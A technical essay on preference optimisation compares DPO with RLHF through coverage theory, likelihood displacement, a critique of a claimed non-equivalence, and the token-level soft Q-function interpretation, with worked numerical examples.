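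The result is only as good as the reward model. A pessimistic version therefore optimises the worst case over a family of plausible reward models. Both this and the original version performed about as well as earlier direct methods on unbiased preference data. On biased data, both did significantly better than DPO and IPO, especially the pessimistic version.

### Responses that nobody compared

Even with bounded targets, the best policy is usually not unique when there are too few comparisons. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that DPO and IPO both control the ratio between two compared responses, which does not keep each response's own probability close to the reference.

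In the earlier example, the true rewards are 0, 1 and 2, and β = 1. Suppose annotators compare A and B often enough to avoid one-sided labels, but never see C. They prefer B 73% of the time. The DPO loss is then at its minimum whenever the policy makes B 1.63 times as likely as A, and C can have any probability below one.

| Probability of C | Probability of A | Probability of B | DPO loss | Implied reward of C minus that of A |
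|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.376 | 0.614 | 0.582 | −2.7 |
| 0.20 | 0.304 | 0.496 | 0.582 | 0.5 |
| 0.529 | 0.179 | 0.292 | 0.582 | 2.0 |
| 0.99 | 0.004 | 0.006 | 0.582 | 6.5 |

Only the third row is the RLHF optimum. If each response has its own parameter, gradient descent from the reference model raises B's logit, lowers A's by the same amount, and ends with C's probability at 0.20. The implied reward for C is then 1.5 too low. In a network with shared parameters, C's probability depends on how similar the network's internal representation of C is to those of A and B.

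C's reward is also unknown in RLHF, so the reward model has to estimate it. Given that estimate, the second stage has a single optimum. If the estimate is between 0 and 2, C's probability is between 0.13 and 0.53. The policy can still be wrong, but the penalty limits the size of the error.

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) made this difference precise in *The Importance of Online Data*. They consider compared responses drawn from the reference model and measure coverage by the largest value of π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x). If this ratio is at most C_max, a reward model's average squared error on the policy's responses is at most C_max times its average squared error on the reference model's responses. So when C_max is small, a reward model that is accurate on the data is also accurate on the policy's responses.

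Global coverage requires one bound to hold for every possible policy, including one that always gives the same response. The bound must therefore be at least one divided by the smallest probability that the reference model gives to any response. In the example, this minimum is 5, but for text it is far larger. If a response has 100 tokens, each with a probability of one half, its probability is about 8 × 10⁻³¹, so the bound must exceed 10³⁰.

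Local coverage requires the bound only for policies within some KL divergence of the reference. Song and colleagues prove that local coverage is sufficient for RLHF that trains on samples from the current policy, but that DPO can't guarantee good performance without global coverage, even when the true rewards are bounded. The difference comes largely from the KL penalty. KL(π‖π_ref) is an average over the trained policy's responses, so estimating it requires samples from that policy. RLHF takes these samples and can limit the divergence directly. DPO doesn't, and Song and colleagues prove that a policy trained with it can end up with an infinite divergence from the reference, even though DPO is derived from an objective that penalises this divergence.

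These worst-case results show that DPO fails on some problems, but not how often it fails on real ones. Local coverage is also a stronger assumption than it sounds. Its bound is always finite but can grow exponentially when the policy favours a response that is rare under the reference, so the guarantee for RLHF is useful in practice only if we assume the bound is reasonably small. The experiments of 2025 address the separate question of how far the theory explains measured differences between online and offline training.

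The proof suggests a fix, which Song and colleagues call hybrid preference optimization. It keeps the DPO loss on the labelled pairs and adds a KL penalty estimated from fresh samples of the policy, which need neither labels nor a reward model. At summarising Reddit posts, it had a higher win rate than DPO, as judged by GPT-4, and stayed closer to the reference. It also beat DPO on general chat benchmarks. In the example, the penalty would select the single row in the table's family that is closest to the reference. C would stay near 0.2, because a penalty cannot supply the missing information about C's reward.

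### Why chosen responses become less likely

During DPO training, the probability of the rejected responses usually falls, as expected, but the probability of the chosen responses often falls too. The DPO loss allows this because it depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios, but why it happens is less obvious.

Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, trace the decline in implicit rewards to the choice of reference policy. The relevant identity takes one line. Average the log-ratio over responses that the reference model would write:

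Σ_y π_ref(y|x) log( π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ) = −KL(π_ref‖π)

This is the KL divergence in the opposite direction from the one in the RLHF penalty. A KL divergence is never negative, so the average is zero when training starts and below zero once the policy differs from the reference. Multiplying this average by β gives the average implicit reward, which is −0.33 in the three-response example even at the exact optimum.

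The identity covers every response the reference model might write, but the chosen responses are only those that won a comparison. Suppose that 90% of the reference model's responses are mediocre, with a reward of 0, and 10% are good, with a reward of 3. Suppose also that there are so many possible responses that none appears twice. Annotators compare random pairs and choose between them with Bradley–Terry probabilities. About 82% of the chosen responses are then mediocre, because both responses in most pairs are mediocre.

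At β = 1, the RLHF optimum multiplies the probability of each good response by 6.9 and that of each mediocre one by 0.34. The average log-probability falls by 0.52 for chosen responses and by 1.01 for rejected ones. The log-probability of chosen responses can therefore fall even when training is perfect, because probability moves from mediocre winners to good responses that rarely appeared in the comparisons. At β = 5, with the same data, the average log-probability rises by 0.03 for chosen responses and falls by 0.07 for rejected ones. The identity holds at both values of β, so it doesn't determine whether chosen responses become more or less likely.

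The identity settles the question in one common case. If developers first fine-tune the reference model on the chosen responses, and the model matches their distribution, then the chosen responses are typical samples from π_ref and their average log-ratio must be negative. But this average is over the whole distribution. The responses in a training set have a tiny share of the reference model's probability, so a model that memorised them could make them all more likely by making text outside the dataset less likely. The identity predicts that responses in the training pairs will become less likely only if training changes their probabilities as it does those of similar responses. It doesn't apply to pairs that came from a different model.

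Song and colleagues offer a more hopeful reading that fits the 90-to-10 example. When the data contain only suboptimal responses, a model that generalises well should make both responses in a pair less likely and better, unseen responses more likely. They find that without such generalisation, DPO can mistakenly raise the probability of bad responses.

Another account, which Razin and colleagues described in 2024 under the name likelihood displacement, concerns how similar the network's representations of the two responses are. In a simple case, each response is a single token z, whose score before normalisation is w_z · h, where w_z is a fixed vector and h is the network's hidden state. A gradient step that increases the gap between the scores of tokens a and b moves h in the direction w_a − w_b, so the score of every other token z also changes, in proportion to w_z · (w_a − w_b).

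If a and b have similar vectors, this direction may be only weakly aligned with what they share and strongly aligned with the vector of some third token c. Suppose a small step of size η changes the scores of a, b and c by η, 0 and 3η, and their probabilities are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. The probability-weighted average change in score is 1.5η, and each token's log-probability changes by its own score change minus that average. The log-probabilities of a and b therefore fall by 0.5η and 1.5η, while that of c rises by 1.5η. The gap between a and b has widened by η, as the loss required, but both have lost probability to a token that was not in the comparison.

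The two explanations are compatible. The identity concerns an average over the reference model's responses, while the network account can explain why some pairs lose more probability than others. Neither shows whether the responses that gain probability are good. A falling probability for chosen responses is therefore weak evidence of failure on its own, and sampling from the model to check what it now writes would be a better test.

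### Does the equivalence require a good reference model?

Yang and colleagues make a stronger objection. They claim that DPO and RLHF optimise equivalent objectives if and only if, for every pair in the dataset,

log( π_ref(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_l|x) ) > −( r*(y_w) − r*(y_l) )/β

This condition requires the RLHF optimum to give the preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one. It fails when the reference model gives the worse response so much more probability that the reward gap, divided by β, can't reverse the order. If the claim were true, the equivalence would fail in the very cases where people use preference training.

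A case with two responses is enough to test it. Let the reference model give the better response a probability of 0.1 and the worse one 0.9, with a reward gap of 1 and β = 1. The left side of the condition is log(0.1/0.9), or −2.20, and the right side is −1, so the condition fails. The RLHF optimum gives the better response

0.1e / (0.1e + 0.9) = 0.232

and still prefers the worse one.

We now train with DPO on labels from the Bradley–Terry model, where annotators choose the better response 73.1% of the time. As in the previous section's example, the loss is lowest when the implicit rewards also differ by 1, which at β = 1 means h = 1. The log-odds of the better response are then −2.20 + 1 = −1.20, or a probability of 0.232. This is the RLHF optimum, which DPO has reached even though the condition fails. Azar and colleagues had already stated that, when Bradley–Terry holds, the RLHF objective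 and the expected DPO loss have the same optimal policy, with no such condition on the reference model.

The claimed proof mishandles the labels. In the appendix, Yang and colleagues concede that the substitution central to DPO's derivation is valid whichever response the RLHF optimum prefers. They then put DPO's optimum at an infinite gap in favour of the preferred response. That is correct if every label for a pair favours the same response, but then the gap is infinite whether or not their condition holds.

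The proof that the condition is necessary relies on the same assumption. It takes a pair that violates the condition, shifts the RLHF optimum slightly towards the preferred response, and calculates that the DPO loss falls, but it counts only the votes for that response. In the test case, raising h from 1 to 2 lowers the loss on those votes by 0.19, but the total loss rises by 0.08 once the 26.9% of opposite votes are included. The calculation also never uses the violated condition, so it would imply that DPO and RLHF differ on every pair, including those on which they agree according to the other half of the theorem. That half assumes Bradley–Terry proportions, so the two halves make different assumptions about the data, and the "only if" claim does not stand.

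One useful point remains about what both methods optimise. Lowering the DPO loss means improving the odds of the preferred response relative to the reference model, and a policy can do this while still producing the worse response most of the time. Yang and colleagues call the set of such policies an "undesirable solution space". In the test case, this space contains the RLHF optimum. They acknowledge in the appendix that RLHF can also prefer the worse response, and describe this as the correct trade-off between reward and divergence. This possibility is a good reason to question the reference model or the value of β, but it doesn't distinguish DPO from RLHF.

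This seems to be common. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct and β at 0.1, they found that 45.5% of the pairs in a standard dataset violate their condition. The reward gap divided by β averaged only 0.20, while the reference model's log-odds had a standard deviation of 46.69. I wouldn't read all of this as misalignment, because a response's log-probability is a sum over its tokens, and a response that is 50 tokens longer can easily be 50 units lower regardless of quality. The reward scale is also doubtful. An average of 0.20 after dividing by β means a reward difference of 0.02, which under Bradley–Terry would make the annotators' choices nearly random. A reward difference of 1 would raise the divided gap to 10, which is still small next to 46.69.

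The proposed method, constrained preference optimization, subtracts a margin inside the DPO loss, so training pushes harder for the preferred response when the reference model gives the responses low probabilities. With the standard dataset, its length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 26.6%, against 25.1% for DPO. The gains were much larger when the reference model was deliberately degraded by fine-tuning it on rejected responses. With 20% of the data used this way, the method scored 27.6% and DPO 17.2%; with 40%, the scores were 24.3% and 16.0%.

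These experiments support adding a margin when the reference model is poor. They can't show that DPO departs from RLHF, because they include no RLHF run with the same spoiled reference and the same β. The new method is also derived from a different objective, the RLHF objective plus a term that directly favours the preferred responses. It may do better because staying close to a bad model was the wrong goal.

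The inferred reward is not distorted in the test case, because the log-ratios still differ by the true reward gap. Ranking the responses by the trained model's probabilities alone would put them in the wrong order, so inferring a reward from a DPO model also requires the reference model.

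## April 2024: the language model read as a token-level value function

A language model writes one token at a time, but the derivation of DPO treats a whole response as a single choice. RLHF mixes the two views, since its reward model scores complete responses while its second stage adjusts the probability of each token. That stage usually uses a value network, which predicts the remaining reward from the text so far. In *From r to Q*, released in April 2024, Rafailov and colleagues tried to resolve the mismatch between tokens and whole responses by deriving DPO again for single tokens. They concluded that a language model's logits, the scores it gives to possible next tokens before normalisation, form a value function.

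A token-level derivation leaves the DPO loss unchanged, because the log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. It adds an interpretation of the partial sums, which should measure how much an unfinished response is worth. Ordinary reward models are bad at judging unfinished responses because they learn from complete ones. In *TreeBoN*, Qiu, Lu and colleagues (2024) cut long responses off at a third of their length and found that a reward model's scores for the fragments had little correlation with its scores for the finished text.

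### Writing as a path through a tree

In the token-level decision process, a state s is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, and an action a is the next token. The next state s′ is s with a appended, so transitions are deterministic. The process stops when the model produces an end-of-response token, and no reward follows. No state can occur twice, because the text only gets longer. The states therefore form a tree, with the prompt at the root and a complete response at the end of each branch.

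Each token may earn a reward r(s,a), and the Bradley–Terry model compares the totals:

P(y_w preferred to y_l) = σ( Σ r(s,a) along y_w − Σ r(s,a) along y_l )

Standard RLHF is the special case in which the last token receives the reward model's entire score and the other tokens receive zero. The KL penalty still applies at every token.

### Soft values

Let V*(s) be the most that a policy can expect to collect from state s onwards, counting rewards minus the KL penalty. For a finished response it is zero. Now suppose we already know V* for every state that is one token longer than s. Choosing the next-token probabilities at s is then a problem with a single step, in which token a pays r(s,a) + V*(s′). The solution has the same form as the one for whole responses:

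π*(a|s) = π_ref(a|s) exp( (r(s,a) + V*(s′))/β ) / exp( V*(s)/β )

V*(s) = β log Σ_a π_ref(a|s) exp( (r(s,a) + V*(s′))/β )

Starting from the finished responses and working backwards gives a value to every state in the tree.

Rafailov and colleagues fold the reference probability into the Q-function:

Q*(s,a) = r(s,a) + β log π_ref(a|s) + V*(s′)

This is the soft Bellman equation (for the last token, V*(s′) is zero). The other two formulas become

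V*(s) = β log Σ_a exp( Q*(s,a)/β )

π*(a|s) = exp( (Q*(s,a) − V*(s))/β )

The word "soft" refers to the log of a sum of exponentials, which replaces the maximum used in ordinary reinforcement learning and approaches it as β goes to zero. A language model uses the last formula to turn logits into probabilities at a sampling temperature of β, so any model's logits can serve as Q*.

Some papers keep the reference policy outside the Q-function. For example, *ShiQ* (2025) has a theorem in which π* is proportional to π_ref exp(q/β). The values and the policy are the same either way, but sampling from this form requires running the reference model too, whereas sampling needs only the logits when the Q-function includes the reference policy.

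The token-level optimum is also the same policy as the whole-response optimum. *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias* (2026) shows this by starting from the whole-response solution and summing over every way of completing a prefix. If the reward R arrives at the end, the value of a prefix is

V*(s) = β log Σ π_ref(completion|s) exp(R/β)

with the sum running over all completions. At the prompt itself this is β log Z(x). Summing over completions also avoids the error in the first section's three-road example.

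### From token rewards back to the DPO loss

To recover the reward, take the logarithm of the optimal policy, which gives β log π*(a|s) = Q*(s,a) − V*(s), and substitute the soft Bellman equation for Q*:

β log( π*(a|s)/π_ref(a|s) ) = r(s,a) + V*(s′) − V*(s)

A token's log-ratio, times β, is its reward plus the change in value that it causes. Call this the token's score. If we add up the scores along a response, each intermediate value appears once with a plus and once with a minus. Only the value of the prompt, s₀, survives, because a finished response has value zero:

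Σ β log( π*(a|s)/π_ref(a|s) ) = Σ r(s,a) − V*(s₀)

Two responses to the same prompt share V*(s₀), so it cancels in the Bradley–Terry formula, just as β log Z(x) did before. Replacing π* with a trainable model gives the DPO loss.

Stopping the sum after t tokens gives a score for a partial response, which the whole-response derivation doesn't provide. This score is the reward earned so far plus V*(s_t) − V*(s₀). When all the reward comes at the end, the score of a partial response is the change in V* since the prompt.

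### A tree with two tokens

Suppose a response has two tokens. The first is a or b, and the second is c or d. The reference model gives every choice a probability of one half, and β is 1. The reward at the end is 2 for ac, 0 for ad, and 1 for bc or bd.

The values follow from the formula above:

V(a) = log( ½e² + ½e⁰ ) = 1.434

V(b) = log( ½e¹ + ½e¹ ) = 1

V(start) = log( ½e^1.434 + ½e¹ ) = 1.240

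| Token | Reward | Value afterwards | Score | Optimal probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 1.434 | +0.194 | 0.607 |
| b | 0 | 1.000 | −0.240 | 0.393 |
| c after a | 2 | 0 | +0.566 | 0.881 |
| d after a | 0 | 0 | −1.434 | 0.119 |
| c or d after b | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.500 |

Token a scores +0.194 even though it earns no reward itself and the mean reward under the reference model is 1 after either token. Its score is positive because the policy can still choose a better continuation after a. The optimal policy then picks c 88% of the time, for an expected reward of 1.762, or 1.434 after subtracting the KL penalty of 0.328. After b, no continuation is better than another.

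The scores of a and then c add up to 0.760, which is the reward of 2 minus the prompt's value of 1.240.

These scores depend on the reference model and the weight β as well as on the rewards. If the reference model followed a with c only 10% of the time, V(a) would be 0.494 and a would score −0.285. That would change a from a good first token to a bad one, even though the rewards are the same and ac still beats bc by exactly 1. With the original reference model and β = 5, a scores only 0.049, because a heavier penalty reduces the benefit of steering. A low score therefore does not by itself show that annotators dislike a token.

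### Totals without locations

Now move some of the reward to the first token while keeping the total for each response the same.

| Reward on a | Reward on b | c after a | d after a | c or d after b | V(a) | V(b) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1.434 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | −1 | 0.5 | 0.434 | 0.5 |
| −3 | 4 | 5 | 3 | −3 | 4.434 | −3 |

In every row, the reward on a plus V(a) is 1.434, and the reward on b plus V(b) is 1, so all the scores and the policy are the same. Annotators who compare complete responses by total reward also make the same choices in every row. The comparisons and the trained policy therefore determine each response's total reward, up to the usual constant, but not how that total is divided among its tokens, as with potential shaping in the first section's four-token example.

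That may seem to conflict with Lemma 1 of the paper, which states that under mild assumptions rewards and optimal Q-functions correspond one to one in the token-level process. Q* determines the reward, since r(s,a) = Q*(s,a) − β log π_ref(a|s) − V*(s′), and V* can be computed from Q*. For the other direction, suppose two different rewards had the same Q*. Working backwards from the finished responses, we reach a first place where the rewards differ. The rewards agree everywhere after it, so V*(s′) is the same for both, and the two Q-values must differ by as much as the rewards do, which contradicts the assumption that Q* is the same.

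The proof depends on the tree structure because it works backward from a last state. If a process could return to an earlier state, there would be no last state to start from, which is why earlier work such as Hejna and Sadigh's relied on a discount factor below one. The proof also requires responses to have a maximum length, because otherwise some branches would never end. Rafailov and colleagues extend the argument to image generators that remove noise in a fixed number of steps, because the step number keeps any state from recurring.

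The lemma connects rewards to Q-functions, and many Q-functions give the same policy. Adding 7 to every logit in one state changes no probability, but it lowers the reward computed from the logits by 7 for the token leading into that state and raises it by 7 for every token leaving it. The training loss depends only on probabilities, so it does not determine these shifts.

*Generalist Reward Models* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) computes token rewards from the raw logits of models that have had no preference training. Over a complete response, the arbitrary shifts in the logits cancel, and the total reward is the response's log-probability times a temperature α, plus a constant for the prompt. The paper accepts the usual ambiguity about the expert's true reward and instead proves a bound on errors in comparing responses. If the model's log-probabilities are within ε of the expert's at every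 token, the predicted preference probabilities are off by at most αHε/2 for responses of H tokens. Since a probability can't be off by more than one, the bound for 100 tokens and α = 1 is uninformative unless ε is below 0.02. The result also assumes that the people who wrote the training text were maximizing a reward plus an entropy term.

Theorem 1 makes the best of the ambiguity. It treats two token-level rewards as equivalent if they differ only by potential shaping, and it states that every class of equivalent rewards compatible with Bradley–Terry contains one of the form

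r(s,a) = β log π(a|s) − β log π_ref(a|s)

The potential has to be zero at every finished response, because otherwise the shaping would add different amounts to different responses and change which one people prefer. DPO represents the member of the class given by the scores in the first table, which are the optimal advantage of the regret model. So DPO can represent the preferences and the optimal policy for any token-level reward, provided that both responses start from the same prompt and run to the end.

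Labels on complete responses determine a score for each token, but not a reward. The total for every possible response fixes the policy, and the probability of starting with *a* must equal the probability of *ac* plus that of *ad*. In practice, the labels cover a tiny part of the tree, so most of the scores depend on how the network generalises.

A convention can also determine the rewards. In text, the obvious choice for the economists' anchor action is the end-of-response token, which is available in almost every state. If we set the reward for stopping to zero, that token's log-ratio gives V* in each state, and every other reward follows. A token's reward is then the total for a response that stops just after it minus the total for one that stops just before it. Standard RLHF instead puts the whole reward on the final token. Both conventions fit any set of comparisons equally well, but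 the anchored one would require rating many sentences that break off in the middle.

Asking annotators about fragments would help only if they judged what each fragment has already achieved. People who see half a proof are likely to judge whether it will succeed, so their answers would reflect value as well as reward.

### When someone else writes part of the text

Rafailov and colleagues suggest that DPO on complete transcripts could train models for long conversations, or for tasks such as browsing the web. The derivation does not carry over directly, because there the next state depends on what a user or a website replies. The soft Bellman equation then contains the average of V*(s′) over possible replies, and the telescoping sum becomes

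Σ β log( π*(a|s)/π_ref(a|s) ) = Σ r(s,a) − V*(s₀) − Σ ( V*(s′) − E[V*(s′)] )

The last sum measures luck, or how much better the replies were than expected. It differs between two transcripts of the same task, so it does not cancel.

For example, suppose a model asks a clarifying question and the user either gives a useful answer, for a reward of 2, or gives up, for a reward of 0. Suppose also that the model has only one possible continuation in each case. Its tokens then have the same total log-ratio in both transcripts, so DPO predicts that each transcript will be preferred half the time. Annotators who judge by total reward will prefer the transcript with the useful answer 88% of the time. No choice the model made explains this preference. A real network does have alternatives after each reply, so training it with this loss will change the probabilities of tokens that didn't cause the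 difference in reward. This problem would not arise if annotators judged only the quality of the model's decisions, as in the regret model.

### Coloured words and wider searches

The theory predicts that a trained model should give a low score to the token at which a response goes wrong, even though its training labels covered only complete responses. Reinforcement learning researchers call this credit assignment. Rafailov and colleagues looked for it in Pythia 2.8B, a small open language model that they trained with DPO to summarise Reddit posts. Their main example is a post from someone who asked for a salary of 38,000 to 45,000 dollars and was offered 38,000. They took a correct summary, changed the offer to 250k and the entry-level job to a management position, and coloured each token by its score. The changed words stood out while most of the others kept similar scores, and the second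 error was visible even after the first. Examples in the appendix show the same result for a "busted knee" and an "iPhone" that did not belong in their summaries.

Rafailov and colleagues call this evidence qualitative, and it consists of a handful of pictures with errors that they inserted. Another possible explanation is that DPO merely made the model more confident. Suppose it raised each reference probability to the power 1.2 and renormalised. Before renormalising, a token with a reference probability of 0.001 would have a log-ratio of −1.38, and one with a probability of 0.5 would have −0.14. Words that don't fit the post would then stand out even if the model had learned nothing about preferences. Checking how the model scores words that are surprising but correct would help to separate the two explanations.

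Later evidence is mixed. *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025) coloured a pair of responses in the same way and found that DPO scored individual tokens imprecisely. A modified method gave higher scores to critical tokens, such as "descending order", and penalised the mistakes in the losing response. This is again a single pair, chosen to illustrate a competing method. On held-out comparisons, the modified method also had a larger average gap than DPO between the winner's and the loser's implicit rewards (0.74 against 0.54), but these are totals for whole responses rather than scores for individual tokens.

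*Se-DPO* (2026) tracked token scores during training. The ranking of tokens by the size of their scores came to resemble the final ranking, but the top fifth at earlier checkpoints had only limited overlap with the top fifth at the end. In a separate run that learned explicit token weights, the early and final top fifths shared 33.6% of their tokens, compared with 20% expected by chance. This doesn't refute the theory, since scores are bound to change while a model is learning, but it makes a colouring from a single checkpoint a weak basis for claims about which words matter.

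The other experiment in *From r to Q* concerns search. Suppose a program extends a prompt by several tokens and rates each extension by the rewards so far, plus β log π_ref for each token, plus the value of the state it reaches. By the identity for token scores, this rating equals

V*(s₀) + Σ β log π*(a|s)

The first term is the same for every extension, so the best extension is the one with the highest probability under the optimal policy. Searching for high-probability text under a DPO model could therefore replace a search that needs a separate value network.

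Rafailov and colleagues tried this with beam search, which keeps the few most likely partial responses at each step and extends all of them. They tested it on 256 held-out Reddit prompts, using GPT-4 to compare the results to the summaries people had preferred. Five beams raised the win rate by 10 to 15% over a single beam. With more beams, the summaries became much longer and the win rate fell.

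If the gain is in percentage points, it is large enough to be real, since a win rate near one half on 256 prompts has a standard error of about 3 points. It is less clear that the gain comes from the value function. Beam search may improve a summariser that has had no preference training, and running it on the reference model would show by how much. Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline with more beams to the search exploiting errors in a learned reward. That is plausible, but the growth in length does not follow from the formula. Each extra token can only lower a response's total log-probability, so a thorough search for the most likely response should favour short ones. Some detail of the search, such as dividing the total by the length, may explain the growth.

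Even a perfect search would not maximise the reward, because the rating includes the reference probabilities. In the three-response example from the first section, the optimal policy at β = 5 gives its highest probability, 0.429, to the response with a reward of 0, the lowest of the three, so a search for the most likely response would return that one.

### If every model is optimal for some reward

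Rafailov and colleagues concluded from Lemma 1 that a language model is always the optimal soft Q-function for some reward. Because this is true of every possible model, it can't predict what any particular model will do. A network with random weights is optimal for a reward that favours the gibberish it writes, and an unchanged copy of the reference model is optimal for a reward of zero everywhere.

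Other work supports the objection. *SequenceMatch* (2023) had already used a one-to-one correspondence between rewards and Q-functions to train text models by imitation, without preferences. Blondel, Sander and colleagues (2025), in *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models*, derive the correspondence from the chain rule of probability alone (the probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities). In their setting the soft Bellman equation follows from that rule, so it holds for any model that writes token by token, however it was trained. As a claim about what a model is, the value-function reading therefore amounts to a change of notation. *Direct Value Optimization* (2025) restates the claim as a formal proposition that includes the phrase "under some reward", and *Supervised Optimism Correction* (2025) applies it to the logits of pretrained models.

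The notation still helps show what next-token prediction can express. Blondel and colleagues point out that computing rewards from logits takes one step per token, and all the steps can run in parallel, while computing logits from rewards means working backwards through every state. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ responses of 100 tokens. The right logits in effect already contain the result of this backward computation, so predicting one token at a time does not rule out planning ahead. But the result applies to functions that can take any value at each state, and it does not establish how close a real network comes to such a function.

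One way to make the claim testable is to fix the reward in advance. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) starts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we may ascribe goals to a system to the extent that doing so helps predict its behaviour. It measures how much better than chance a soft-optimal policy for a given utility function predicts what the system does. A reward computed from the model's own probabilities passes this test by construction, so passing is not evidence for the claim. The test is more informative with a reward that could fail it, such as annotators' ratings that were not used in the calculation.

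*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) takes a different approach and counts how many randomly drawn reward functions a policy is optimal for, since some policies are optimal for more of them than others. This works for policies that always take the best action, but it doesn't transfer easily to soft-optimal policies. Each soft-optimal policy has a family of rewards with exactly one free number per state, so no policy has a larger family than another. To tell them apart, one would have to add a preference for some rewards, such as simple ones.

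The objection does not apply when the claim about DPO concerns a particular reward, the annotators' own. Data can then show whether the totals agree with people's choices on new responses, but that was already true of the whole-response version. The token-level version adds a prediction about prefixes. To test it, one can take a reward measured independently of the model, have the reference model complete a prefix many times, and compute β times the log of the average of exp(R/β). If the DPO model has learned the optimal policy for that reward, subtracting the same quantity computed from the bare prompt should give the prefix's score. In the two-token tree, sampling completions of a would give 1.434 and sampling from the start would give 1.240, so the model should score a at 0.194. A model could rank complete responses well and still fail this test, and the coloured examples do not show whether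 the prediction holds.

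## 2023 to 2026: using the implicit reward to steer, label and assign credit

A DPO model and its reference model can together score any response or token, including text that neither generated. Researchers have used these scores to steer other models as they generate text, to label new training data and to identify which tokens helped during reinforcement learning. A cruder score might have worked as well, so an improvement alone doesn't support the IRL reading, and the choice of baseline matters as much as the size of the gain.

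### Steering a large model with two small ones

Fine-tuning a large model is expensive. Emulated fine-tuning, which Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2023, fine-tunes a small model instead and transfers the change to a large one during generation. Proxy tuning, which Liu and colleagues proposed in 2024, uses the same arithmetic. For each possible next token, both methods add the small models' log-ratio to the large model's log-probability and then renormalise:

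π(a|s) ∝ π_large(a|s) × π_tuned(a|s) / π_small(a|s)

The formula for the KL optimum suggests why this should work. β times the log-ratio of the two small models is an implicit reward. If we maximise that reward with the large model as the reference and the same β, the optimal probability of a whole response is proportional to π_large(y|x) π_tuned(y|x)/π_small(y|x). This holds however the small model was tuned, because every model is optimal for its own implicit reward.

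That result holds for whole responses. Renormalising at every token gives a different policy, because a token's score includes a change in value, and the small models' values are calculated as if a small model will write the rest. To see the effect in the two-token tree from the previous section, suppose the small model is the tree's reference model, which gives every choice a probability of one half. Suppose the large model also starts with a or b equally often, but follows a with the good token c only 10% of the time.

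| Policy | Probability of a | Expected reward | Reward minus KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large model, unchanged | 0.500 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Steered token by token | 0.607 | 0.94 | 0.67 |
| Optimum for the large model | 0.376 | 0.96 | 0.78 |

Steering makes *a* more likely because it is a good start for the small model, although it is a bad one for the large model. The expected reward still comes close to the optimum because the correction at the second token is right. But the policy moves further from the large model than necessary, and it achieves less than half of the possible improvement in the penalised objective.

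Someone could have invented this method without any theory of rewards, by reasoning that whatever tuning changed in a small model should also help a large one. The theory adds a definite target and predicts that steering will go wrong where the two untuned models would continue the same text differently. Comparing the steered model with a fine-tuned large model shows how much performance steering loses, but testing the reward interpretation requires checking where those losses occur.

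### Searching over unfinished responses

Best-of-N sampling generates N complete responses and keeps the one that a reward model rates highest. Qiu and colleagues' TreeBoN starts several responses, scores these partial responses with a DPO model, drops the weak ones and continues each of the strong ones in several ways. The score comes from the token-level theory, in which β times a partial response's total log-ratio measures the change in soft value since the prompt.

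A soft value suits this kind of search because it gives more weight to high-reward continuations than an average does. In the two-token tree, the average reward after a is 1 and the best is 2, while the soft value is 1.434. A search that samples two continuations of a and keeps the better one has an expected reward of 1.5, so the value it uses for a should be above 1.

With equal computation, TreeBoN beat best-of-N in 65% of comparisons on TutorEval, a set of questions for AI tutors, and in about 60% or more on three other datasets. With 6.3% of the computation, it still won 55%. These results support using the scores for pruning, but they don't show that the scores are soft values. Qiu and colleagues got their best results from a weighted sum of the token scores, and only the unweighted sum equals a change in value. They also used DPO models to guide different generators, so the mismatch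 described for steering applies here too. A value network trained to predict the final reward from a fragment would be a more demanding baseline than best-of-N, which doesn't use fragments.

### A model that labels its own samples

*Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (Chen et al., 2024) introduced DICE, a method that uses a DPO model to label data for its own next round of training. The model generates several responses to a prompt, ranks them by implicit reward, and trains on the resulting pairs. The prompt's unknown constant doesn't affect the ranking, because all the responses being ranked share the same prompt.

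It isn't obvious what a model can learn from its own labels. Suppose the first round reached its optimum, and the second takes the resulting model π₁ as its reference, keeps β, and labels pairs with the Bradley–Terry probabilities for the implicit reward r̂. The new optimum is then

π₂(y|x) ∝ π₁(y|x) exp(r̂(x,y)/β) = π_ref(y|x) exp(2r̂(x,y)/β)

which is the policy that the first round would have produced with half the β. In the three-response example, the probability of C rises from 0.529 to 0.801, exactly as it does when β falls from 1 to 0.5. The extra round has learned nothing new about the annotators. If the response with the higher score always wins instead, the labels are one-sided and the optimal gap has no limit.

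Real training can still benefit, because the new pairs contain responses the model itself writes. The original comparisons may provide little information about these responses, and DPO can leave their probabilities almost unconstrained. The implicit reward must then correctly rank responses outside its training data, an ability that the tests of 2024 and 2025 measured. A systematic error, such as a preference for length, would grow with each round.

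Two baselines would separate these possibilities. One is a single round of DPO with a smaller β. The other is a second round in which an explicit reward model, trained on the original comparisons, labels the same new samples. If the explicit model does as well as the implicit reward, the gain comes from the new samples and doesn't depend on which kind of reward labels them.

### Token scores as rewards for PPO

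Standard RLHF gives PPO one reward at the end of each response. Reinforced Token Optimization, which Zhong and colleagues proposed in 2024, first trains a model with DPO and then uses that model's token scores as rewards for PPO. These rewards are meant to help PPO learn faster by indicating which tokens were good.

If the reward R comes at the end and the scores are exact, the telescoping sum from the previous section shows that the scores from state s to the end add up to R − V*(s). V*(s) doesn't depend on which token comes next, so subtracting it only makes the updates less noisy. Such a term is called a baseline, and PPO's value network already provides one.

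For example, suppose the policy writes a and then d, for a reward of 0. Summing the scores from each token onwards gives −1.240 for a and −1.434 for d. Using only the final reward and a constant baseline of 1.240 gives −1.240 for both tokens. Both methods make a less likely, although d was the mistake and a's own score is +0.194. Avoiding this would require using each token's score alone and ignoring what follows, which is correct only if the scores are correct.

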